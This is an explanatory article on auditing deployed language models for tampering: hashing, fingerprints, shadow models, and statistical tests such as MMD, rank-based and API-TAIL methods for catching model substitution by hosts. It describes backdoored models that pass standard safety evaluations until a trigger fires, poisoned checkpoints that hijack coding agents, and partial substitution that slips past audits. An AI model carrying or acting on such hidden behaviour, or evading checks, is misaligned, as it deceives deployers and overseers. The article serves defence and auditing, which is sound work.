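# Checking a trained AI model for tampering and hidden behaviour: output tracking, fingerprints, shadow models and repeated benchmarks

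## What is checked after training, and against what

Checking a trained AI model means examining it after training to find out whether anyone has altered it and whether it contains behaviour that ordinary testing does not show. Most current work concerns large language models, which write text and code and increasingly carry out tasks for users as agents. The checks mainly serve deployers, who put a trained model to use on their own machines or through another company's service. Researchers and regulators need them too. A regulator who assesses a model once usually assumes that the provider will keep serving that same model.

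Deployers check models after training because they seldom get an earlier chance. They take models from other companies or public repositories. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence programme TrojAI, notes that deployers often cannot see the training data or the training process.

A company wants an assistant for its programmers. It chooses an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the files for anyone to download, and approves it after testing it for a few weeks on an office machine. The company doesn't own enough hardware to serve the whole staff, so it pays an outside host to run the model and sends every request there. Six months later, the security team wants to check whether anything is wrong with the model. The team still has the files it tested and the old test results. It can also query the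 endpoint, the address at which one provider serves one named model, but it cannot inspect the host's data centre.

### What the host is running

A language model consists of weights, which are large tables of numbers that training produced, and code that uses them to turn an input into an output. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), which announced a scanner for hidden behaviour, begins by separating the two because an attacker can tamper with either.

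The model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose the next token it computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i,T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

*T* is the temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice is. Suppose only three tokens are in play, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At *T* = 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At *T* = 0.5 the first rises to 87%, and at *T* = 0.1 it passes 99.99%, so the software picks that token practically every time. A token's logprob is the logarithm of its probability at *T* = 1, here −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. The software draws a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, so the logprob of a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x* is a sum over its tokens:

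$$\log P(y\mid x)=\sum_{t}\log P(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The output distribution for a prompt is the set of all possible answers, each with its probability. That set is too large to list, so a checker either samples answers from it or reads the log probabilities of the first token or two.

Identical requests to a served model do not always return identical logprobs, so comparing two responses is not enough to show that the model has changed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks and found that the logprobs varied around an average. This happens because the host processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the other requests slightly affect the arithmetic. Successive requests may also run on different processors. Any check on a served model is therefore a statistical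 test, with a false-alarm rate (how often it flags a model that is unchanged or clean) and a power (how often it flags one that somebody has changed).

One way to change a finished model is fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples and usually shifts all the weights a little. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a kind of fine-tuning that takes less computation because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the add-on is the product of two thin tables, one 4,096 by *r* and the other *r* by 4,096. With *r* = 8, the value Chauvin and colleagues used, the two thin tables hold about 65,000 numbers in total, compared with 16.8 million in the original. The changes LoRA makes can be tiny. On a small Qwen model, Chauvin and colleagues found that one step of LoRA training moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one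 step of ordinary fine-tuning.

Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, such as 4 instead of the developer's 16. This saves memory and money but alters the outputs somewhat. A system prompt is a set of instructions the operator places before every user's message. Editing it doesn't change the weights, but it can change the model's behaviour more than substantial fine-tuning would.

What a checker can see depends on access. With black-box access, the checker sees only the text the model returns. Grey-box access adds the logprobs, and white-box access adds the weights and the activations, the intermediate values the model computes on the way to an answer. Most commercial services don't offer grey-box access. Chauvin and colleagues tried every endpoint on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers. Of the 710 that answered, 164 (23%) returned logprobs, and only for the top 5 to 20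 tokens.

The company in the example therefore has white-box access to the copy on its own disk and black-box, perhaps grey-box, access to the endpoint. It can run Microsoft's scanner, which requires the model files, on the disk copy but not on whatever the host has loaded. A company that rents a closed model such as GPT-4.1 has no disk copy and must run all its checks through the endpoint.

### Two questions

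"Is anything wrong with it?" is really two questions. Is this still the model that the company approved? And was the approved model clean?

The first question is whether the endpoint's output distribution, *Q*, matches the approved model's, *P*. Chauvin and colleagues, following earlier work, count two services as equivalent if and only if *P* = *Q* for every prompt. The second question concerns hidden behaviour, which a model shows under certain conditions but not in ordinary testing. Deployers worry most about backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone planted on purpose and that a particular input or condition, called the trigger, sets off.

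Suppose the checkpoint (a saved set of weights) that the company downloaded already contained a backdoor when its publisher uploaded it. The host loads those exact files with the approved settings and never changes them. Then *P* = *Q* for every prompt, including those with the trigger, which activates the same backdoor in the disk copy and the endpoint. A perfect test of the first question would correctly pass this endpoint every time. It would also pass the endpoint of a second company with a clean checkpoint and an equally careful host, so a pass can't show which company has the backdoor.

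A yes to the second question doesn't guarantee a yes to the first either. If the approved model was clean but the host later adds a line to the system prompt, the answer to the first question becomes no while the second stays yes.

The same gap limits the simplest check, the cryptographic hash, which is a short code computed from a file. Changing one bit of the file changes the code, so if the hash of a file on the company's own disk matches the publisher's, nobody has altered the file since the publisher computed the hash. But *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, says that signatures, hashes and records of origin "do not independently establish behavioral safety". Safe file formats stop a model file from running malicious code when someone opens it, but they don't affect what the model has learned to do. There is also no standard way yet to verify a model's integrity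 across platforms. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), another survey, notes that Hugging Face, a public repository of models, has introduced signing but that few publishers use it. A hash of the company's own copy also can't verify which model a host is serving, because the company cannot read the host's files to hash them.

The two questions also differ in what the checker can compare the model against. For the first, the checker can use the approved copy. For the second, the company has no version of the model that it knows to be clean, so checkers use substitutes, such as the base model from which the suspect was fine-tuned or a set of models they trained themselves. Every substitute requires an assumption. Using the base model, for example, assumes that it is clean. If it already contained the backdoor, the two models will behave the same way when the backdoor is triggered,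 and the comparison will not reveal it.

### Where a change can enter

Tampering can start as early as the training data. A reviewer can read the instructions in ordinary software, but a model learns its behaviour from examples. Banerjee points out in a newsletter from the compute policy team at IAPS, a policy institute, that someone with access to those examples can corrupt the model's outputs without leaving an obvious trace in the finished weights.

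The next entry point is the checkpoint. Public repositories carry many thousands of models fine-tuned by third parties, and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists checkpoints with trigger-activated behaviour among the entry points for attack, alongside software packages, prompt templates and datasets. Backdoors in a downloaded model can persist through later adaptation, including fine-tuning on one's own data. Add-ons such as LoRA adapters are another entry point. An adapter is a small separate file, often by a different author from the base model's, and a company that checked the base model carefully may load the adapter with little checking.

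Microsoft's *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) reported that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can hijack coding agents, with results including remote code execution, where an attacker's commands run on someone else's machine. A backdoor in a chatbot produces bad text, but one in a coding agent can do more damage because the agent often has access to a terminal and company files.

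*Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that another Microsoft team, publishing in the same week, had implanted a backdoor in a finished model without retraining it, and that the model then behaved normally in standard safety evaluations. Microsoft had not seen attackers use the technique. The researchers also found that AI agents could spot the alteration, though reliable detection required the original weights for comparison. Microsoft therefore advises deployers to compare every checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and again after each update. One of the researchers, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, added that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". The company in the example can follow Microsoft's advice for the files on its disk, but after an update on the host's side it has no new checkpoint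 to compare.

The serving software sits between the weights and the user. The possible changes that Chauvin and colleagues list include new versions of the numerical libraries, different processors, quantised versions of the model that a provider might quietly substitute to save money, and lighter models at busy hours. An attacker can also get in here, through one of the dozens of software packages an agent typically depends on.

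### The Grok incidents of 2025

The system prompt is the easiest part to change. Three times in 2025, altered instructions reached users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok also answers posts on the social network X.

In February, Grok began to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had changed the system prompt without asking anyone for confirmation, as Nolan reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025). Users found the line responsible because xAI had left the system prompt visible, and the company removed it.

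In May, xAI's chatbot repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in its public replies. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" by an employee, Newsday (2025) reported. The company had a review process for prompt changes, but someone had bypassed it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

The July incident was the worst and the hardest to diagnose from outside. Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Over the preceding holiday weekend, xAI had deliberately updated Grok's published instructions to tell it not to avoid politically incorrect claims, as Czopek (2025) reported, and an observer could reasonably have blamed that update. xAI's first statement, in Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025), mentioned training and updating the model.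 xAI later said that a change to upstream code on 7 July had brought discarded instructions back into use for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reported that the company blamed the system prompt, not the underlying language model. Even with full access, xAI had to run repeated tests to find which lines of the instructions were responsible, according to a company statement that Willison (2025) reproduced.

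If xAI's accounts are right, a hash of Grok's weights would have matched on all three occasions. Checking whether an endpoint still behaves as approved therefore requires testing the whole service, including its instructions and software.

### Four causes that look alike

Tampering is an unauthorised change to a model's weights, instructions or serving software. The February and May incidents fit that definition. But the company intended the July holiday update, and the return of the old instructions two or three days later was a serving fault. In each case, users saw a chatbot that had started to answer differently.

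Measuring a model's outputs cannot show whether a change was authorised. Grok's answers would have been the same if a manager had approved the February edit. The effects of a change are also an unreliable guide to motive. Fine-tuning with harmless data and good intentions can weaken a model's safety training, so an honest update may look like sabotage. A serving fault can also look like a deliberate downgrade, as some users suspected in 2025 when errors in Anthropic's serving systems made its Claude models' answers worse.

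The remaining cause is hidden behaviour learned by accident. Unlike with the other causes, nothing has changed since approval. A model learns a wrong shortcut from its training data, such as associating cows with grass because most photographs of cows show them in fields. Reese and colleagues call such flaws natural trojans ("trojan" being another word for a backdoor) and warn that an attacker who discovers one may be able to exploit it just like a planted one. Microsoft also says that "benign failures" can produce behaviour that resembles a backdoor. The origin may hardly matter to a deployer deciding whether to keep using the model, but it matters a lot to one deciding whether to contact the police or the supplier.

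Changes on hosted endpoints are common enough for this to be a practical problem. Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models, where a customer might have expected the most stability. That comes to 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If changes arrived at random at that rate, the company in the example would have roughly a one-in-three chance of at least one change in its six months. This estimate is rough because the rate ranged from zero at some providers to 2.2 a year at another, and because the study used a high threshold that would have missed small changes. The method also cannot distinguish a new model from new infrastructure. The researchers had asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, but two did not reply and two said they could not share details.

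### The family of checks

The checks differ mainly in what they compare the model with. A fingerprint is an identifying feature of a model, either robust (meant to survive later changes) or sensitive (meant to break if the model changes at all). A reference model is a copy or relative of the model that the checker trusts. The checker trains shadow models, some clean and some deliberately backdoored, to learn how the two kinds differ. A clean benchmark is a fixed test set that contains no triggers and was not in the model's training data.

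| Check | What it compares | Access it needs | Question it addresses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparing output distributions | The endpoint's answers with a trusted copy's answers to the same prompts | Black-box, plus a copy to run | Same model? |
| Tracking over time | The endpoint's outputs now with its own earlier outputs | Grey-box for logprobs, black-box for text | Same model, since tracking began? |
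| Fingerprinting | The model's identifying features with those on record | Black-box to white-box, depending on the fingerprint | Same model (sensitive), or same origin (robust)? |
| Shadow models | The suspect with models the checker trained | Usually white-box | Clean? |
| Single reference model | The suspect with one trusted copy or relative | White-box for weights, grey-box for logprobs | Clean, if the reference is? |
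| Clean benchmark | Today's score with the score at approval | Black-box | Same model, if the change moves the score? |

The benchmark row is the most likely to mislead. A backdoored model can score as well as a clean one when the test set contains no triggers to set off the backdoor, so a good score does not show that a model is clean.

For the company in the example, the access column largely determines where to run each check. To find out whether the model is clean, it should examine the files on its disk, where white-box methods work, and ideally it would have done so before approving them. To find out whether the endpoint serves the model it approved, it has to test the endpoint itself. Unlike a customer of a closed model, it can run the approved copy, send both the same prompts and compare the answers.

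## Comparing a served model's answers with a trusted copy

Even an honest host's answers will differ from those of the copy on the company's disk, because the serving software draws each token at random. They can differ even with the randomness turned off. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 chat prompts to commercial endpoints, with the software set to always pick the most likely token. None of the answers exactly matched those from a local copy of the same model, probably because of small differences in arithmetic. A checker therefore has to compare how often each source gives each kind of answer.

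The claim under test is still that *P* = *Q* for every prompt. Nobody can try them all, so the checker tests the claim on a chosen set. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a two-sample test. The checker collects one sample of answers from the trusted copy and another from the endpoint, then works out whether the samples differ by more than chance would explain. The starting assumption, called the null hypothesis, is that *P* = *Q*. The checker chooses a false-alarm rate in advance, commonly 5%, which means rejecting the null hypothesis only when the samples differ more than they would in 95% of cases where *P* = *Q*. The test's power, or its chance of detecting a real difference, then depends on how far *Q* is from *P* and on the number of answers. A pass can mean that the two distributions are equal on those prompts, or just that the sample was too small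 to reveal a difference.

### A yes-or-no example

Suppose that a prompt allows only "yes" or "no". The trusted copy answers yes 70% of the time and the endpoint 60%. One way to measure the gap is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It uses a kernel *k*, a function that scores how alike two answers are, and compares the average likeness within each source with the average likeness between the two:

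$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim P}[k(y,y')]+\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')]$$

The simplest kernel is 1 if two answers are identical and 0 otherwise. Two answers from the trusted copy match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and two from the endpoint match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. An answer from the trusted copy matches one from the endpoint with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. The squared MMD is therefore 0.58 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.54 = 0.02. With this kernel, the squared MMD is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

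The company doesn't know the true percentages and has to estimate them. With *n* answers from each side, the difference between the two observed shares of yes has a standard error of √(0.45/*n*), where 0.45 is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4. To keep false alarms at 5%, the company should react only to differences above 1.96 standard errors. To have 80% power as well, the true gap of 0.1 must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors wide:

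$$n\approx\frac{2.80^2\times 0.45}{0.1^2}\approx 350$$

With 100 answers from each model, the company would catch the difference only about a third of the time. If the difference were half as large, the company would need roughly four times as many answers.

A textbook formula gives the threshold for yes-or-no answers, but there is no such formula for long texts, so checkers often use a permutation test. They pool the answers from both sources, split them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and compute the MMD between the groups. They repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. If *P* = *Q*, the real split should look like any of the random ones, because it makes no difference which source an answer came from. The *p*-value is the share of random splits with an MMD at least as large as that of the real split. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the checker flags the endpoint if the *p*-value is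 below 0.05.

Real audits can be nearly as simple as the example. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask an endpoint to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, and compare the frequencies with those from a trusted endpoint. Five such questions and 250 requests were enough to detect most complete substitutions among 16 models, at an estimated cost of 0.3 to 4.8 US cents for the four models they priced. This test needs fewer requests than the yes-or-no example because models differ greatly in which number they pick most often. Single-token fingerprints also use this difference.

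### Model Equality Testing

Short lists of options don't tell the company much about how the endpoint writes code. Gao and colleagues wanted a test that users could run on their own tasks, with answers of 50 tokens or more. Exact matching fails there because two long answers are almost never identical, even when they come from the same model. They used the Hamming kernel instead, which counts the positions at which two answers have the same token:

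$$k(y,y')=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\{y_i=y'_i\}$$

The Hamming kernel gives "the red house" and "the old house" a score of 2 out of 3 because two of the three words match. With several prompts, the test compares only answers to the same prompt and averages the results. On one Llama model, the Hamming kernel detected 4-bit quantisation 93% of the time, while the exact-match kernel detected it about 5% of the time, no more often than chance.

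The Hamming kernel measures only how often each token appears at each position, so it can miss differences in how tokens are combined. Suppose one model writes "A A" half the time and "B B" the other half, while another writes "A B" and "B A" equally often. The two models never give the same answer, but the MMD is zero because each token appears half the time at each position in both.

The main simulations compared the original weights of five models with quantised versions and with versions that watermark their text by biasing word choice in a way that software can later recognise. Each set of prompts contained 25 Wikipedia snippets in five languages, with an instruction to continue the paragraph. The researchers drew 250 answers from each of the two versions being compared, an average of ten per prompt, at temperature 1. The median power was 77.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

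Results varied widely around the median. The test caught 8-bit quantisation every time on the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, but only 8% of the time on Llama-3.1 8B and 6% on Gemma-2 9B, barely above the false-alarm rate. It did better on fine-tuning, where its power exceeded 50% after just 42 training steps, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It also caught a complete swap for a model from another family in every trial.

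In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues ran the test on 31 endpoints where nine companies served four of Meta's Llama models. They flagged 11: all four at Amazon Bedrock, all four at Perplexity, two at Groq and one at Fireworks. Each audit cost at most a dollar. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. These figures are out of date, since both the models and the endpoints have changed. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose four endpoints all passed. The researchers disclosed this and shared no results with any provider before publication.

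A flagged endpoint could still perform as well as the original model. On a set of programming problems, Fireworks' flagged Llama-3.1 8B endpoint solved 68%, compared with 67% for Meta's weights at full precision. Groq's flagged endpoint for the same model solved 26%.

The test also had less power in the survey than in the simulations. Endpoints return text rather than tokens, so the researchers had to compare answers character by character. This reduced the test's power against 8-bit quantisation on Llama-3 8B from 79% to 30%. Using five times as many answers raised it to 96%.

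### One answer per prompt

Getting ten answers to every prompt costs money, and repeated prompts don't look like ordinary use. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the endpoint, because the repetition is done on the trusted copy. The company would run the test as follows.

1. Take 100 prompts of the kind that users really send. Get one answer to each from the endpoint and 100 answers to each from the copy on disk, with the same settings.
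2. Score every answer with the trusted copy. At each position, list the possible next tokens from likeliest to least likely and note the rank of the token that actually appeared. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks, so an answer made up entirely of first choices scores zero.
3. For each prompt, find where the endpoint's answer falls among the 100 trusted ones. If its score is higher than 80 of them, its percentile is 0.80. Break ties at random.
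4. Test whether the 100 percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the endpoint serves the approved model, its answer to a prompt comes from the same distribution as the other 100, so it is equally likely to rank anywhere among them. This holds whether a prompt's answers are usually predictable or strange, so the company can combine percentiles from 100 different prompts in one test. A substitute that picks unlikely tokens more often would produce too many percentiles near 1.

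The last step uses the Cramér–von Mises statistic, which puts the percentiles in order, *r*₍₁₎ to *r*₍ₙ₎, and adds up their squared distances from an even spacing:

$$W=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(r_{(k)}-\frac{k-0.5}{n}\right)^2+\frac{1}{12n}$$

The checker flags the endpoint if a value this large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. The audit takes 100 paid requests and 10,000 answers from the local copy.

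Zhu and colleagues compared their test with the MMD test at 100 requests each, less than half the number Gao and colleagues used. A host might substitute only some answers, so they averaged each test's statistical power, or chance of detecting the substitution, over every share of substituted answers from none to all. Against 4-bit versions of small Gemma, Mistral and Llama models, their test averaged 0.39, 0.59 and 0.64, and the MMD test averaged 0.21, 0.50 and 0.63. Neither test reliably detected 8-bit versions of the Gemma and Mistral models. Hidden system prompts that switch off a model's safety behaviour were much easier to detect, with averages between 0.86 and 0.90.

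The MMD test flagged one live endpoint, a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face, in every trial, while the rank test flagged it in 19% of trials. The endpoint was leaving off the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one place and ruined the position-by-position comparison. When the researchers put the space back, the MMD test flagged the endpoint in 21% of trials.

### Partial substitution

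A host that wants to save money doesn't have to replace every answer. It can send a share *ε* of the requests to a cheaper model, with output distribution *R*, and answer the rest honestly. This is partial substitution, and the customer then receives a mixture:

$$Q_\varepsilon=(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon R$$

The difference between *P* and *Q*ε is *ε* times the difference between *P* and *R*, so the squared MMD is multiplied by *ε*². Suppose that in the yes-or-no example, the 60% is the yes rate of a substitute that answers one request in ten. The endpoint's overall yes rate is then 69%, the squared MMD is 0.0002, and the company would need about 33,000 answers from each side instead of 350.

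Cai and colleagues measured this effect on two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, using 8-bit versions as the substitutes. When 20% of the answers came from the substitute, the power of the MMD test fell to about 5%, so an audit would flag a cheating host no more often than an honest one.

Cai and colleagues also found weaknesses in the other methods they compared. Text classifiers, which are models trained to recognise who wrote a text, had distinguished different models about 98% of the time in earlier work, but they could tell a model from its 8-bit version only 49% to 52% of the time, no better than guessing. When asked what they were, models usually named their family or developer, but fewer than 5% of direct questions about size or quantisation got a reliable answer. Logprobs gave the strongest evidence where a provider returned them. Checkers also use logprobs to follow one endpoint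 over time, along with border inputs, which are prompts on which two tokens are almost tied. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software check then available could reliably catch a determined provider. They suggested secure hardware that can attest which model it is running, but only the provider can install it, and it reduces throughput by about 3% on a busy server.

Detecting a substitute can take fewer requests when some answers are rare from the claimed model and common from the substitute, because the checker can count those answers and ignore small shifts in the average. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) does this with an audit called IRIS, which requests random numbers and strings. When such answers are common enough, the number of requests needed grows roughly as 1/*ε*, compared with 1/*ε*² for a comparison of averages. IRIS caught 30% substitution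 with a mean power of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 1.7%, counting only pairs of models that its prompts could tell apart well.

### When honest hosts differ

So far *P* has been a single distribution, which requires the company to know exactly how an honest host would run the model, and often it doesn't. The trusted copy answers yes 70% of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the same weights answer yes 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 84% of the time. An honest host that lowers the temperature this way therefore shifts the answers more than the substitute does, which answers yes 60% of the time. Gao and colleagues found that their test detected a wrong temperature 97% to 100% of the time on unchanged weights. That is useful if the company specified the temperature, but it leads to a false accusation if the host was free to choose it.

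Hosts also choose settings other than temperature. Many add a default system prompt. Some apply penalties that make a token less likely once it has appeared, to stop the model from repeating itself. Others restrict sampling to the most likely tokens. Few hosts document these settings. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) defines the object under test as a served instance of a model, which includes the weights, their numerical precision and the serving settings. A test based on text alone cannot show which of these parts differs from the reference.

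"The same model" is thus better understood as a set of distributions, one for each legitimate way to serve it. If *C* is the list of legitimate configurations and *P*c is the model's output distribution under configuration *c*, the null hypothesis becomes

$$H_0:\; Q=P_c\ \text{ for some } c\in C$$

Statisticians call this a composite null. To reject it, a checker has to rule out every configuration on the list. Gao and colleagues had used a list of two in their survey, flagging an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of the weights.

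Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CertClaim*, showed that comparing a service with a single reference can be badly misleading. They ran the model Qwen3.5-27B as a coding agent in nine configurations that its documentation or common practice allows, and audited this honest service with six existing methods. All six wrongly flagged the service in at least one configuration. The MMD test, the rank test and IRIS each flagged it in every audit where the service had switched off the model's reasoning, the working-out it does before answering.

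Better evidence did not solve this problem. Using their own measurements, Lu and colleagues flagged 69% of honest audits when they compared the service with its default configuration alone, but 1.4% when they compared it with all nine configurations. Across their tests on open-weight models, increasing the data fourfold raised average false alarms against the default from 24% to 37%. The honest service did differ from the single reference, and more data made that difference easier to detect.

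### Counting the answers that no setting explains

Allowing for more legitimate configurations prevents false alarms but reduces the test's power to detect substitution. In the yes-or-no example, if an honest host may answer yes anywhere from 70% to 84% of the time, the company must accept that whole range, and a host that substitutes one answer in ten moves the figure by only one percentage point. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) try to recover the lost power by looking for a few answers that seem out of place while most are unchanged. Partial substitution produces this pattern, whereas a change of settings shifts all the answers together.

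Their method scores each answer by how surprising its tokens are under the claimed model. The surprisal *s*t of a token is its logprob with the sign reversed, computed here at a temperature *T*. The trusted copy also provides the average surprisal *H*t to expect at that position if the model were writing, and its variance σt². The score of a whole answer is the total excess over what one would expect, divided by its standard deviation:

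$$z(T)=\frac{\sum_t\big(s_t(T)-H_t(T)\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_t\sigma_t^2(T)}}$$

For answers that the model itself wrote at temperature *T*, *z* should be close to a standard bell curve around zero, where values above 3 are rare. In the earlier example, three tokens had probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, and so surprisals of 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41. The average surprisal is 0.83 and the standard deviation is 0.65. If another model writes 30 tokens and uses all three equally often, its average surprisal is 1.41 per token, and the total excess is about 17. The standard deviation over 30 tokens is 0.65 × √30 ≈ 3.6, so *z* is about 4.8.

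If all 200 answers in an audit scored 4.8, the host might simply be running the right model at a very high temperature. If 190 scored near zero and ten scored 4.8, no single temperature would account for both groups. The method therefore fits the temperature first. It tries every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero:

$$\hat T=\arg\min_T\left|\sum_{r=1}^{N} z_r(T)\right|$$

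This step, called temperature alignment, absorbs most of the shift that affects the whole batch. The method then counts *K*, the number of answers that still score above 3.

Penalties and default prompts have effects that a temperature cannot fully imitate, so some honest configurations still produce a few high scores. To set the threshold, Mei and colleagues generated answers locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and simulated many honest audits of each. For every configuration they found the count that 95% of honest audits stay at or below, and took the largest of these counts as the threshold:

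$$\tau=\max_{c\in C}\,q_{0.95}(K\mid c)$$

An endpoint fails if *K* exceeds the threshold τ, which was between 5 and 8 answers out of 200. Without the alignment step, τ would have to cover every permitted temperature at once, which left the test with no statistical power in three of the four test conditions.

The four conditions came from two claimed models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, each tested with short answers at a fixed temperature and with longer answers at the host's default settings. To measure false alarms, the team audited 26 ordinary endpoints with 200 requests per audit, and the highest rate for any endpoint was 6.9%. The team judged these endpoints honest based on published information and a short test of whether they obeyed the temperature setting, so the 6.9% is a true false-alarm rate only if the hosts' descriptions were accurate.

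To measure power, they mixed real answers from substitute models with answers from a local copy of the claimed model. The table gives the power for 200 requests with 10% of answers substituted.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's platform | 0.42 | 0.00 |
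| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The team then ran adapted versions of the MMD test and the rank test with the same list of configurations and the same threshold rule. When 10% of the short answers came from the main substitute for each claimed model, both tests had zero power. The MMD test also had zero power when the team used sampling closer to the test's original design, even with 25% of answers substituted. Both older tests look for a shift in the batch as a whole, and the honest configurations had already raised the threshold above any shift that such a small share of substitutes could cause.

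One substitute was Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model and the same size. When its developer's own platform served it and it wrote long answers, API-TAIL detected the substitution at most 7% of the time, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted. Yet the method caught the same release from an outside provider 69% of the time with only 200 requests and 10% of the answers substituted, so how a host serves the substitute evidently affects detection too.

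Lu and colleagues found a similar limit with a different method, CertClaim. It combines several kinds of evidence, including how an agent works through coding tasks, and rejects a service only if no single legitimate configuration explains all of it. Its AUC averaged 0.99 across 18 test settings. It performed worst on blends of a coding model with its predecessor, some of which changed the agent's behaviour less than the permitted settings did. If a substitute's answers fall within the range that legitimate configurations produce, a test with a low false-alarm rate has to accept it.

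The result of an audit therefore depends on who decides which configurations are legitimate. Mei and colleagues count 4-bit weights as legitimate, so their test is not designed to catch a host that quantises the model to 4 bits without disclosing it. Lu and colleagues count even an official 4-bit version as a substitute. A list of legitimate configurations can also be too short. API-TAIL flagged one endpoint in 79% of audits on short answers and 99% on long ones, although the endpoint's host documents that it adds a system prompt.

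The company in the example has an advantage over an outside auditor because it can write the list into its contract with the host, naming the precision, decoding settings and system prompt the host may use. It can then set the threshold by running its own copy under exactly those configurations. The threshold is the largest of the honest counts, so removing a configuration from the list can lower it but never raise it.

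## Detecting changes in a served model over time

A customer of a closed model such as GPT-4.1 has no trusted copy to run, but it can save the endpoint's answers and compare them with later ones. The company in the example may want to do the same, since a few short requests an hour cost less than keeping a second copy of the model running.

If *P*₀ is the endpoint's output distribution when tracking begins and *P*ₜ is its distribution at a later time *t*, the null hypothesis is now *P*ₜ = *P*₀. This test is useful only if *P*₀ was acceptable. A host that substituted a cheaper model before the first request would pass every later test, as long as it kept serving that model. The company can check *P*₀ by comparing the endpoint with its own copy on the first day. The customer of the closed model has to trust that *P*₀ was acceptable.

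Tracking uses the same prompts every time, so a shift in the answers has to come from the service. In ordinary use, the questions people ask and the documents a system retrieves change along with the model, as Xie (2026) points out in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*. A shift in everyday answers could come from any of these.

### Why identical requests return different logprobs

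Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A model adds thousands of products to compute a single score, and the order depends on how the software divides the work among the processor's cores.

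Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argues that changes in batch size are the main reason a served model gives different outputs for the same request. Many engineers had blamed cores finishing in an unpredictable order. The low-level routines, called kernels, usually give the same result for the same batch, but they may divide the work differently when the batch size changes, which depends on how many other customers are sending requests at the time. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that such a server lacks batch invariance, the property that one request's output does not depend on the other requests in its batch.

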